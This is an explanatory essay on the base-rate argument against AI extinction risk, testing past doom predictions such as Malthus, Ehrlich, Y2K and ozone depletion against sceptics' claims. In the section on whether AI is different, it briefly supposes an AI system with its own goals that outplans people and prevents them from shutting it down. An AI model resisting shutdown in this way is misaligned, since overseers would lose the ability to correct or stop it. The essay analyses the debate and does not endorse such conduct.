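# "Every past doom prediction was wrong": the base-rate argument against AI risk

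## The argument and the people who make it

The base-rate argument against AI risk is a reason people give for doubting that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity. In its everyday form, it starts with a list of past fears. Thomas Malthus thought population would outrun the food supply. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, expected mass starvation in the 1970s. In the late 1990s, experts warned that computers around the world would fail when their clocks reached the year 2000 (the Y2K bug). People also panicked about bicycles, radio and the Walkman. Since the world is still here, people who make the argument conclude that there is no need to take predictions that AI will kill everyone very seriously.

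Many people now have a chance to use the argument. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that almost everyone there and at its rival OpenAI sees a decent chance that their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) describes getting questions about extinction that week from people who rarely talk about AI.

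An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. Suppose a commuter wants to know whether tomorrow's 8:15 train will be late. It ran late on 12 of the last 40 working days, so the base rate is 30 per cent, which is a decent forecast for someone who knows nothing about trains. Forecasting from how similar cases turned out is called taking the *outside view*, while forecasting from the details of the case at hand, such as the weather and the engineering works, is taking the *inside view*. A weakness of the outside view is that the forecast depends on which past cases the forecaster chooses to count. If snow is due, and the train ran late on four of the last five snowy mornings, perhaps the right figure is 80 per cent.

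### Three arguments under one name

The everyday version runs together three arguments with different premises, and a reply that damages one of them can leave the others standing.

The survival argument is about what has happened to humanity:

1. Humanity has never been destroyed in all the time it has existed.
2. How often an outcome has occurred in the past is a good guide to how often it will occur in future.
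3. So the destruction of humanity is rare, and its destruction by AI in the coming decades is unlikely.

The track-record argument is about forecasters:

1. Many people have predicted that civilisation or humanity would soon come to an end.
2. Every such prediction that has come due has been false.
3. The prediction that AI will destroy humanity is a prediction of the same kind.
4. So it deserves little weight.

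The demand argument is about believers:

1. People want stories of doom.
2. People who want such a story will tend to believe it whether or not it is true.
3. So the fact that many people believe AI will destroy humanity is little evidence that it will.

The survival argument doesn't depend on anyone having made a prediction, and the demand argument doesn't depend on any prediction having failed. The arguments also support conclusions of different strengths. Only the survival argument gives a probability for the event itself. The track-record argument gives a reason to trust the predictors less, though how far that distrust should extend to their reasons is open to dispute. The demand argument supports the weakest conclusion. If people would believe in AI doom about equally readily whether or not it was coming, their belief is uninformative. This removes one reason for thinking doom likely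 but does not make doom itself any less likely.

The survival argument, as people usually state it, is that the base rate of human extinction is zero. None of the writers below relies on it much, and one comes close to rejecting it.

### Pessimists Archive and its admirers

Much of the material for the track-record argument comes from Pessimists Archive, a website and newsletter that collects old press clippings of alarm about new technology. Its stated purpose is to educate people about "the history of technophobia and moral panics". A moral panic is a wave of public alarm out of proportion to the threat that set it off. Louis Anslow, a writer and technologist who contributes opinion pieces to The Daily Beast, founded and curates the archive. Outside organisations support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress".

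Anslow's posts cover campaigns against beepers, the Walkman and artificial ice. Pessimists Archive displays an endorsement from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who praised it for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations" and wondered whether today's statements about AI and extinction would end up there too. As Ng's phrase suggests, the site collects alarms about things that turned out well. The collection shows that such alarms are common, but it can't show what share of all alarms were false because it leaves out the ones that came true.

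Anslow treats the fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics about new things. In June 2023 he wrote about the mathematician Norbert Wiener as "The Original AI Doomer", and in an October 2026 post on Pessimists Archive he compared the present upheaval in mathematics to the fierce debate among mathematicians in 1976 over a computer's part in a proof. On the podcast episode *Why the AI Panic is a Lie (And It's a Good Thing)* he argues that the current hysteria is about power rather than safety, and blames groups such as politicians and protectionists who have tried to ban new things for centuries. He does not dismiss every worry, though. McBride, in *The only AI fear to take seriously*, advertises an interview in which Anslow discusses one that deserves "serious consideration".

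The archive's best-known admirer is probably the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that every new technology that matters "has sparked a moral panic", and cited the archive as proof. He also concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, so a panic does not show that there is nothing to be concerned about. In his view, a panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern until people can no longer deal with it sensibly. On this account, the clippings are evidence of how people talk about new technology, but not of whether a given technology is dangerous. Alan Jacobs asked in margin notes to the essay whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the archive.

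Andreessen bases his conclusion that AI will not kill everyone on a different argument, that AI is not alive, has no goals and so cannot decide to kill. This is an inside-view argument and doesn't depend on history. He also makes a rough version of the demand argument. He takes an encyclopaedia definition of millenarianism (the belief that a total transformation of society is coming), inserts AI terms in brackets, and concludes that concern about AI risk has become an apocalypse cult. He adds that some of its members are paid to be alarmed. If payment discredits testimony, it also discredits his, because AI is core to many of the startups he invests in (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*).

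Andreessen can also be careless in judging whether past predictions came true. Wright (2024), in *Marc Andreessen's Mindless Techno-optimism*, points out that Andreessen dismisses the outsourcing fears of the 2000s by citing jobs and wages worldwide, when the fear was about workers in countries like the United States.

Archie McKenzie's guest post for the archive's newsletter, *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), is less guarded. McKenzie was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who had just written in *Time* that building a superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. McKenzie opens with the sentence "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", which a reader might take for Yudkowsky's, and then reveals that it is Ehrlich's. This is the track-record argument with one case in the reference class. McKenzie also briefly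 makes the demand argument, that evolution has primed humans to see doom where there is none, and warns about consequences, since Ehrlich's ideas helped to bring about forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China.

McKenzie's best contribution is to ask by what date Yudkowsky will admit he was wrong if doom has not arrived. McKenzie's own answer is never. The question is fair, because a prediction with no date can never be shown to have failed. But Yudkowsky's claim in *Time* is conditional on somebody building a superhumanly smart AI, so years in which nobody does are not evidence against it. Ehrlich attached no such condition, so the passage of time alone could refute him. McKenzie has a better target in Yudkowsky's remark that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten", since those children would reach kindergarten age around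 2028.

### Briggs on prophecy, Pinker on the price of fear

Ryan Briggs draws his reference class from religion. According to the blogger Cold Button Issues, Briggs argues that many people have predicted that super-beings would end the world or completely upend it, and that as far as anyone knows, they have all been wrong. These predictions follow a similar pattern. The Social Science Research Council, an American research body, has published a breakdown of apocalyptic scenarios that begins with a prophetic warning, followed by a period of trials, a point where humanity's survival is at stake, and finally an intervention that saves or judges humanity.

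In a comment under the Cold Button Issues post, Briggs later restated his main claim more narrowly. He wrote that the outlines of AI risk closely match messianic prophecy "in modern secular clothing", which he considers at least an exceptional coincidence. He also singled out as underrated a reply suggesting that AI may be a real danger, which people force into the form of a Christian prophecy because they have no better way to describe something so strange. Anyone who accepts that explanation can acknowledge the resemblance and still reject the track-record argument.

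Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, is more concerned with the harm doomsaying can do. In a *Globe and Mail* essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that false alarms can be catastrophic. His examples are fear of a nonexistent "missile gap", which set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons, which served to justify the 2003 invasion. He also argues that people can worry about only so much, and that exotic scenarios distract them from climate change and nuclear war, which he takes seriously. Finally, he warns that doomsaying can make people fatalistic. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of the respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should therefore focus on looking after themselves and those they love. These are reasons to be careful about sounding an alarm,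 but Pinker acknowledges that they have no bearing on whether the danger is real.

Pinker calls annihilation by AI a 21st-century version of the Y2K bug, which is the track-record argument. He adds that commentators who sow fear look serious while measured ones look naive, which is a form of the demand argument. He also gives inside-view reasons, chiefly that intelligence and the urge to dominate are separate traits which happen to go together in humans. He does not support the survival argument, noting that at least 99 per cent of species have died out, that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and that it is hard to insist that humans will be an exception. He also holds that a probability for a very unlikely event in a complex system is essentially a measure of somebody's confidence. That reasoning rules out alarming figures for AI, along with any reassuringly small figure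 a sceptic might draw from the past.

### Landau-Taylor's life cycle of an apocalypse

Ben Landau-Taylor makes the fullest recent version of the demand argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). He writes that the demand for technological apocalypses is "much greater than the supply", and sets out to explain that demand.

He finds no popular fear of technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1860s the "coal question", whether industry would stop when the coal ran out, occupied intellectuals but did not interest the public. The fear became widespread right after the First World War, when it centred on modern weapons in general. After 1945 people came to expect that one particular technology would end civilisation within their own lifetimes, but the expected cause kept changing, from nuclear bombs through overpopulation, pollution and global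 warming to AI.

Landau-Taylor reads this timing as the mark of a civilisation that lost its faith in progress in the two world wars. It could also be ordinary learning from evidence, since people began to fear technology just after it had done them great harm. He is more convincing on the scares that never caught on. Engineered pandemics stayed a niche worry while other scenarios terrified millions. He thinks this is partly because pandemics fit less neatly into a story about industrial civilisation destroyed by its own hubris. The difference would be hard to explain if alarm simply followed danger.

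In his account, each popular apocalypse follows much the same course. Intellectuals first describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and they usually reason soundly. Radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth, for example, really would kill everyone outside a shelter. Hardly anyone else notices. Some of the intellectuals then paint a vivid picture of how it could happen within a decade or two. Their arguments are looser at this stage, although the careful writers state their assumptions and speak only of scenarios, so nobody can ever publicly prove them wrong. Activists, journalists and novelists retell the story without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the apocalypse. When it doesn't happen, nobody publicly withdraws the prediction, and all but a few people gradually lose interest.

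Landau-Taylor objects to the leap from "possible in principle" to "soon". With AI, he thinks that leap is the main contribution of the people he calls AI doomers. He regards the idea that artificial minds might supplant humanity as old and obvious (there is a robot uprising in the 1920 play *R.U.R.*), and thinks Yudkowsky and others lent intellectual authority to the claim that such minds are close. His Palladium piece therefore reviews the forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when "transformative AI" would arrive assumed what it admitted was a "relatively unrealistic path" because that path was simpler to analyse. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, had to add a note explaining that 2027 was its forecasters' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their medians ran from 2028 to 2032. Katja Grace collects researchers' predictions, but Landau-Taylor,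 citing the forecasting scholars Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, denies that a large collection of such predictions is informative. He says this leaves a group of experts who "just kind of feel a vibe that it's happening soon".

If nobody can forecast when dangerous AI will arrive, nobody can forecast that it is far off either, yet Landau-Taylor remarks that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation. A commenter on LessWrong had made a similar complaint about his earlier essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), saying that it placed the burden of proof on one side only. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) uses the track record to argue the opposite, saying that for ten years the people issuing warnings about AI have been right and the people calling it hype have been wrong.

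Landau-Taylor's own account creates a problem for the track-record argument. If the careful thinkers only ever offered scenarios, then the failed predictions belong mostly to the popularisers and are poor evidence about the careful case. He concedes that in "the realm of pure logic" the popularisers' failures may have little bearing on that case, but replies that the intellectuals happily lend their authority to the popular versions. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, for instance, has used its Doomsday Clock since 1947 to turn scientists' feelings of dread into a media event, and by his account first cited the risk of AI destroying humanity in 2024. That is a fair reason to trust such institutions less, but it does not make the careful argument more likely to be false.

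He does not claim that it does. He agrees with the writers from the 1920s and 1930s that technology's power to destroy grows over time, and thinks people are surely closer to catastrophe now than in 1918, though he cannot say whether it is five or five hundred years away. He therefore wants each prediction judged on its technical merits. Because predictions of doom attract such a large audience, he also wants readers to believe one only if the argument for it is complete. That is a reasonable enough rule for deciding what to believe, but a more doubtful one for deciding what precautions to take, since people insure their houses without a complete argument that there will be a fire.

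## What happened to the earlier predictions

The track-record argument depends on every past prediction of doom having been false. No prediction that civilisation would end has come true yet, but most of the people on the sceptics' usual lists forecast something smaller. Some of them were right, and others were wrong only because somebody fixed the problem first.

### Malthus

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He argued that unchecked population multiplies by a fixed factor in each generation, while the food supply grows only by a fixed amount. Suppose both start at 1, and every 25 years population doubles while the food supply grows by 1. Population would reach 16 and food 5 after a century, and 256 and 9 after two. In his account, long before that, hunger and disease must push up the death rate, or poverty must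 push down the birth rate, until growth stops. Better farming brings no lasting relief, because the population grows until people are as poor as before, which economists call the Malthusian trap.

In *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus*, the historian Bret Devereaux (2025) considers Malthus's logic airtight but all his premises at least a little wrong. He grants that something like the Malthusian trap shows up in places before 1800. Wages often rose after the Black Death, as the theory predicts when fewer people share the same land. But the plague itself probably owed more to trade routes and crowded cities than to a shortage of food. New farming techniques, mills and trade kept giving societies room to grow, and farming populations grew so slowly that the next improvement or invasion often came before they reached the limit. World population has risen more or less continuously since farming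 began. Famine was probably not the main check on population growth, according to Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013), because everyday malnutrition and disease already killed so many people.

After 1800 both halves of Malthus's argument failed. English farmers now grow about ten times as much food on the same land as four centuries ago, according to Our World in Data (2025). And as societies grew richer, people had fewer children. Malthus wrote at the start of that change, when death rates had begun to fall but birth rates had not, and he mistook a single burst of population growth for a permanent law. Devereaux expects world population to peak at around 10.5 billion later this century, and says farmers can already feed that many.

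Malthus is an odd choice to head a list of failed prophets, since he gave no date and described no coming catastrophe. He thought misery had always held population down and always would. Will Petillo makes this point in a passage of *Memetic Judo #1*, a LessWrong post about answering AI sceptics, calling the Malthusian crisis false but "not really a doomsday prediction per se".

### Ehrlich's famines

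Ehrlich did give a date. *The Population Bomb*, which he wrote with his wife Anne and published in May 1968, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes, and that it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts about 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970, and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022, in famines that killed more than 100,000 people. The count leaves out smaller famines and deaths from chronic hunger in ordinary years, so someone defending Ehrlich could reach a much larger number by including them. His forecast about the death rate would still be wrong, because the rate fell in the 1970s.

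He was wrong about the cause as well. In Bangladesh in 1974, food prices soared even though the amount of food per person had not dropped. Our World in Data describes research suggesting that floods led people to expect a shortage, and that panic buying and speculation then caused one. Modern famines come mostly from war and from governments that stop food from reaching people. The World Peace Foundation finds that recent famines killed as many people in five years as all the famines from 1990 to 2000.

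Much of the extra food came from the Green Revolution, the spread of new high-yielding crop varieties through the developing world. In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) compared crops that had received such varieties with crops that had not yet received them, across 90 developing countries. They estimate that the new varieties raised yields of food crops by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. They also find that the gains reduced population growth, the reverse of what Malthus would have expected. They estimate that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, the developing world would have had 223 million more people in 2010.

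An *averted disaster* is a predicted harm that did not occur because people acted on the warning. Ehrlich's famines do not qualify, because the crop research that helped prevent them was well under way when his book appeared. The Rockefeller Foundation had funded wheat research in Mexico since the late 1940s. The International Rice Research Institute opened in the Philippines in 1960 and, before Ehrlich's book appeared, made the cross that led to IR8, the first of the hugely successful rice varieties. But the funders of this research were worried about famine, as well as communist revolution, and concentrated on countries that seemed at risk, so someone who had warned of famine in 1950 could reasonably claim to have helped prevent it. Ehrlich was wrong to say that no such programme could work in time.

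### The bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought population growth would make resources more abundant, challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $1,000 worth. If the metals cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?* records that Simon received a cheque for $576.07 in October 1990. Under the bet's terms, a cheque of that size means the metals had lost more than half their real value, but Human Progress gives the fall as only 36 per cent.

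Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, mentions the bet as an example of Ehrlich's weak mathematics. Bad luck explains his loss at least as well. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for each of the 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of them. The decade he actually bet on was among the 15 worst for his side, and the best was 1998 to 2008.

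Human Progress replies that prices should be compared with wages. Simon wins 54.2 per cent of the ten-year periods up to 2019 if the basket's price is measured by how long an American blue-collar worker must work to buy it. Leaving out years when the United States was at war raises his share to 69.9 per cent. But Simon and Ehrlich had agreed to adjust for inflation, not wages, so this is a different bet. Wages can also rise for reasons unrelated to how much copper is left.

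Long-term prices support Simon more strongly. Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* summarises work by Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, who found that the five metals cost roughly the same in 2022 as in 1900 after inflation, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Prices would probably have risen if the metals were running out. The result of the ten-year bet, though, is weak evidence about scarcity and no evidence about famine.

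### The year 2000

The Y2K bug was a real fault. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a program might read 00 as 1900 and treat a bill as a century overdue. One man in New York got a $91,000 late fee on a rented video. Many of the chips inside industrial equipment also kept track of dates. The OECD reported in 1998 that experts expected 1 to 3 per cent of these chips to fail. There were perhaps 25 billion of them, so even the low figure would have meant 250 million failures.

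Many people predicted that the Y2K bug would cause widespread breakdowns and severe economic damage. A smaller group expected "The End of The World As We Know It", a phrase the economist John Quiggin cites in a working paper on the scare. Governments and companies then spent between $200 billion and $500 billion on repairs, about $100 billion of it in the United States, according to *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, a Slate article from the time. Very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. The failures included a US spy satellite that stopped working for a few days, according to The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*.

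Most accounts of Y2K don't settle whether the repairs prevented a disaster or whether there was never going to be one. But some countries made few repairs, and experts had predicted what would happen to them. Quiggin's *Y2K* describes the dominant view by late 1999 as being that most large organisations in the English-speaking world had fixed the problem in time, but that the results elsewhere would be dire. Governments told travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia, and withdrew non-essential embassy staff. Italy and Russia then had as quiet a New Year as everyone else. *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse* quotes Maggie Parent of the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter as saying, "We expected there to be some significant blowouts," and that the question of why there had been none was "plaguing all of us".

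Defenders of the repairs have two main answers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. This is convincing for Paraguay but much less so for Italy. The other answer is that most of the world's software came from American and other Western companies, whose repairs reached customers everywhere. This explains Italy better, but it doesn't account for the programs that Italian banks and ministries wrote for themselves.

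The Y2K repairs surely prevented many faults, but they probably did not prevent a catastrophe, since countries that did much less did not have one. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) concludes that most of the money was, in retrospect, unproductive or at least misdirected. But the people who spent it could often check whether the danger was real by setting a computer's clock forward to the last minute of 1999 and watching what happened. Many did so and found systems that failed.

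### Coffee, bicycles and the Walkman

The new technologies in Pessimists Archive mostly frightened people in less dramatic ways. In December 1675 Charles II of England ordered the country's coffee houses to close, because he thought the customers were spreading slanders against his government. He backed down within days. He had some reason to worry, since people read the news and argued about politics in coffee houses, and a revolt could start in one. Coffee hardly caused the French Revolution, but in July 1789 the journalist Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside the Café de Foy, two days before a crowd stormed the Bastille.

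When cycling became popular in the 1890s, some doctors wrongly warned that the effort of keeping balance would cause "bicycle face", a strained expression. Moralists feared that bicycles would let young women go about unsupervised, and they were correct. The suffragist Susan B. Anthony praised the bicycle for that. The Walkman raised fears that people would shut out those around them and step in front of cars. In 1982 the township of Woodbridge, New Jersey, made it illegal to cross the street wearing headphones. People in public places do now spend much of their time shut off from each other, though nobody would call the result a disaster.

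*The Doomers Were Right*, an essay from October 2025, argues from cases like these that many of the warnings people now laugh at came true by the standards of those who gave them. Plato's Socrates feared that writing would weaken memory, and few people today can recite a long poem. Modern readers don't mind because their values are different, partly as a result of the change itself. The pattern has exceptions, such as the warning that *Dungeons & Dragons* would turn its players into satanists, which one commenter pointed out did not come true.

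Another commenter objected that the essay mixes up two kinds of doomer, those who predict moral decline and those who predict an apocalypse. Concern about AI belongs with the second kind, while the essay's examples all belong with the first. This is a good objection to using the essay to defend concern about AI risk. But if the moralists who were right about bicycles aren't evidence for predictions of extinction, sceptics can't use the doctors who were wrong about bicycle face as evidence against such predictions.

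### Warnings that deserved more attention

In the 1920s American oil companies began adding lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. That is roughly what happened, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped only in 2021. By 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States had published strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, but cigarette companies disputed it for decades. Smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century, nearly as many as all the great famines between 1870 and 1970.

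Ozone depletion is the clearest example of an averted disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in fridges and spray cans, would thin the layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to phase the gases out under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. The layer is now slowly recovering. Landau-Taylor, in Palladium, includes this among the problems solved by the "normal operation of industry". Manufacturers did develop the substitutes, but the treaty required them to switch.

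Petillo classifies the warnings about ozone depletion and nuclear war as true but averted and, more tentatively, says the same of climate change. Petillo concludes that warnings backed by many leading experts usually describe real threats to human existence, but bases this on only four cases, drawn from memory. Petillo also overstates the danger of ozone depletion, since the scientists were mainly worried about skin cancer and damage to crops and ecosystems.

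### The bomber

Between the two world wars, the fear of air war came closer to a prediction of the end. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that European civilisation would be "wiped out" in the next war, by air power more than any other force. Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, said much the same in a disarmament debate that year, but added the condition "unless air warfare is restrained".

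Baldwin was right that there would be another great war and that cities would burn. Nobody restrained bombing, the war came within seven years, and bombers destroyed much of London, Dresden and Tokyo. But he greatly overestimated what bombing could do. British planners in 1937 feared that a 60-day air assault would kill 600,000 people, while German attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war. Landau-Taylor adds that Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki all had more people than before the war within about a decade. He estimates that the war killed around 7 per cent of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century, and that aircraft, tanks and other new weapons probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths.

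A sceptic can fairly count this as a failed prediction of the end of civilisation. But civilisation's survival would have been a bad reason to ignore Baldwin in 1932, because the war he warned of went on to kill tens of millions of people.

### How many predicted extinction

Hardly any of these people predicted human extinction. Ehrlich came closest, in a 1970 television interview that McKenzie quotes, when he said that by "the end" he meant a breakdown of the planet's capacity to support humanity. *On AI Doom*, a 2026 essay, searches the record for fears of extinction that scientists took seriously and finds that they began with nuclear weapons. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, until they calculated that it would not. In the 2000s, members of the public called the physics laboratory CERN in tears, begging it not to switch on a particle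 collider that they thought would create a black hole, but experts never shared the fear. Some people believe that global warming will wipe out humanity, but most experts disagree. The essay concludes that, besides AI, only nuclear war has caused lasting fear of extinction among both experts and the public.

The table sorts the cases by outcome. Lead and tobacco need their own category, because the warnings were right and people ignored them for decades.

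| Case | What people predicted | Extinction? | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malthus, 1798 | Population always presses against the food supply | No | Yields soared and birth rates fell | Wrong mechanism |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | Not in the book; nearly, in 1970 | Fewer than 9 million deaths in great famines, 1970–2022 | Wrong mechanism |
| Bicycle face, 1890s | Cycling strains the face | No | It did not | Wrong mechanism |
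| Particle collider, 2000s | A black hole swallows the Earth | Yes, but not by experts | Nothing | Wrong mechanism |
| Ozone, 1974 | Ultraviolet light harms people and crops | No | A treaty phased out the gases | Averted disaster |
| Y2K | Computer failures and economic damage | No; a fringe expected collapse | Few failures, even where people made few repairs | Partly right, partly averted |
| Coffee houses, 1675 | Sedition and revolt | No | Some did help revolts along | Partly right |
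| Air war, 1932 | Bombing wipes out European civilisation | No | A terrible war that civilisation survived | Partly right |
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Slow mass poisoning | No | It happened | Right, and ignored |
| Tobacco, 1950 | Lung cancer | No | About 100 million deaths from smoking in the century | Right, and ignored |
| Climate change | Serious and growing damage | Rarely by experts | Warming continues | Still pending |
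| Nuclear war | Destruction of cities, perhaps of humanity | Yes, by some experts | No nuclear war so far | Still pending |

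## Whether the earlier cases are a guide to AI

### What a run of false alarms is worth

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession, which can estimate the chance of something that has never happened. It starts by treating every possible long-run frequency of disaster, from never to always, as equally likely. Each case without a disaster then makes the higher frequencies less likely. After n such cases, the chance of a disaster in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Twenty failed predictions of doom therefore give a 1/22 chance, about 4.5 per cent, that the next one will come true, and 200 give a 1/202 chance, about 0.5 per cent.

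Laplace's rule never gives a risk of zero, however long the list of cases, and its estimate depends on who draws up the list. Someone who counts every preacher who named a date for the end of the world might reach 2,000 cases and a risk of 0.05 per cent. Someone who counts only the fears of extinction that experts took seriously and have since settled has little more than the worry that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. That case alone gives a risk of 1/3. Nobody should believe that number, which comes almost entirely from Laplace's starting assumption, but the rule gives no reason to prefer the longer list. It also assumes that all the cases, including AI, are alike, which people who worry about AI deny.

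Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how the rate of false alarms affects how much a warning should raise our estimate of the risk. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 2 per cent of new technologies are seriously dangerous, and that people raise the alarm about 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 60 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, people would raise the alarm about 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 588 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 606 alarms would be true, so an alarm should raise the estimated probability of serious danger from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent. If people raised the alarm about only 5 per cent of harmless technologies, the estimate would rise to about 27 per cent.

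The track-record argument is strongest here, because the more often people panic over nothing, the less evidence a panic provides. But if people panic equally often about harmless and dangerous things, the estimate stays at 2 per cent. A panic would lower it only if people were less likely to raise the alarm when the danger was real. A sceptic who has shown that alarms provide no evidence still needs a separate reason for thinking the starting figure is small. Some start from the survival argument's base rate of zero. If they mean exactly zero, Bayes' rule would keep their estimate there whatever the evidence, even after an AI had killed half of humanity.

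The base-rate calculation also treats all alarms alike, though some have much better reasons behind them than others. Other chemists could check Molina and Rowland's work on the ozone layer, and once they had, they didn't need to know how often alarms in general turn out to be false.

### Coffee and halibut

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote an essay about the weakest form of the track-record argument after reading an online thread about old fears of coffee. In this argument, which he calls the coffeepocalypse, people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine too. He parodies it by arguing that someone once wrongly thought halibut weren't a kind of fish, so AI is a kind of fish.

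Alexander looks for a stronger version of the argument. It might be that most technologies don't go wrong, but people also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. It might be that the world never ends, but few of the usual examples were predictions that everyone would die, and predictions of mass death have sometimes come true. Or the coffee example might be meant to remind readers of all the other panics they have heard of. In that case, he says, somebody needs to show that false alarms are more common than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. He knows of nobody who has counted them and suspects it may be impossible. He also admits that forbidding people to argue without such a count would end most discussion.

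His most useful point is about hand-picked examples. Suppose someone who wants Russia to win a war mentions that Russia has good tanks. If a hundred things matter in war, Russia is bound to be ahead on at least one, and a partisan will find it, so the remark is almost no evidence that Russia will win. It would be a little evidence if the speaker had picked one of the hundred at random. Pessimists Archive picks its examples as the partisan does, so they are also almost no evidence.

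The halibut parody is a fair reply to someone who cites only the coffee case, but it is less fair to someone who cites a hundred cases, because a long list could at least show that people are easily alarmed.

Alexander finds the same fault on his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who worries about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful energy from the atom less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had enjoyed the story as a warning against calling superintelligence impossible, but one mistaken denial, like one mistaken alarm, can refute only someone who claims to be completely certain.

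### Whether AI is a different kind of thing

The usual reply to the list of old panics is that AI differs from everything on it. Coffee has no goals, and a train can kill people but can't plan ways to stop its owners from switching it off. Even the harmful technologies depended on people continuing to use them, so governments could remove lead from petrol once they decided to. An AI system that pursued its own goals and planned better than the people trying to restrain it might be able to prevent them from shutting it down.

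Sceptics answer that every technology looked special at the time. People often associate this answer with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who prefers the outside view of AI to arguments about what makes it unique. The answer has some force, because if a new feature were enough to exclude a technology from the reference class, no new technology would ever belong to it. Trains, for example, were faster than any earlier form of transport, and Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the jolting and speed might drive passengers mad.

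Still, some new features matter more than others. Nobody had an account of how the speed of trains could kill everyone, whereas it is fairly easy to see how a capable opponent could be more dangerous than a passive tool. The reply therefore succeeds if AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's and the ability to act on them. Andreessen says they won't. Neither the failure of past predictions nor the newness of AI shows whether he is right.

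Hanson's approach is also less reassuring than it first appears, because a record of bad predictions about technology is a reason to distrust confident optimists too. People have wrongly predicted that new technologies would do harm, that they would make life better, and that they would never matter much.

### Whether this century is special

The essayist Freddie deBoer applies the outside view to the whole era. Copernicus showed that the Earth has no privileged place in the solar system, and deBoer's "temporal Copernican principle" is that people should not expect to live at a privileged time. He supposes that the human species will last 300,000 years. A 100-year life covers 0.033 per cent of that (he mistakenly says 0.33), so he argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period in history fell within it. He adds that people overrate their own times because they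 want to be important.

Alexander replies in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the right figure depends on how the events are spread over history. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over time, so deBoer is right about them. The number of great playwrights depends on how many people there are, and about 7 per cent of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Inventions, and the dangers they bring, depend on technical and economic progress. On a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling as an equal step, roughly 20 per cent of all economic growth and about 15 per cent of all productivity growth have happened in deBoer's lifetime. Alexander settles on a 15 per cent chance that the greatest single advance in history so far falls within that lifetime.

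He then borrows Hanson's definition of a "singularity" as an economic change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two, so he doubles his figure to 30 per cent. This method is rough, and it estimates the chance of an economic revolution rather than extinction. He puts the chance of an apocalypse at "maybe 7%", but admits that he doesn't know how to do the calculation. That is the share of all humans so far who would have lived to see the end if it came tomorrow, which is different from the chance that it will come.

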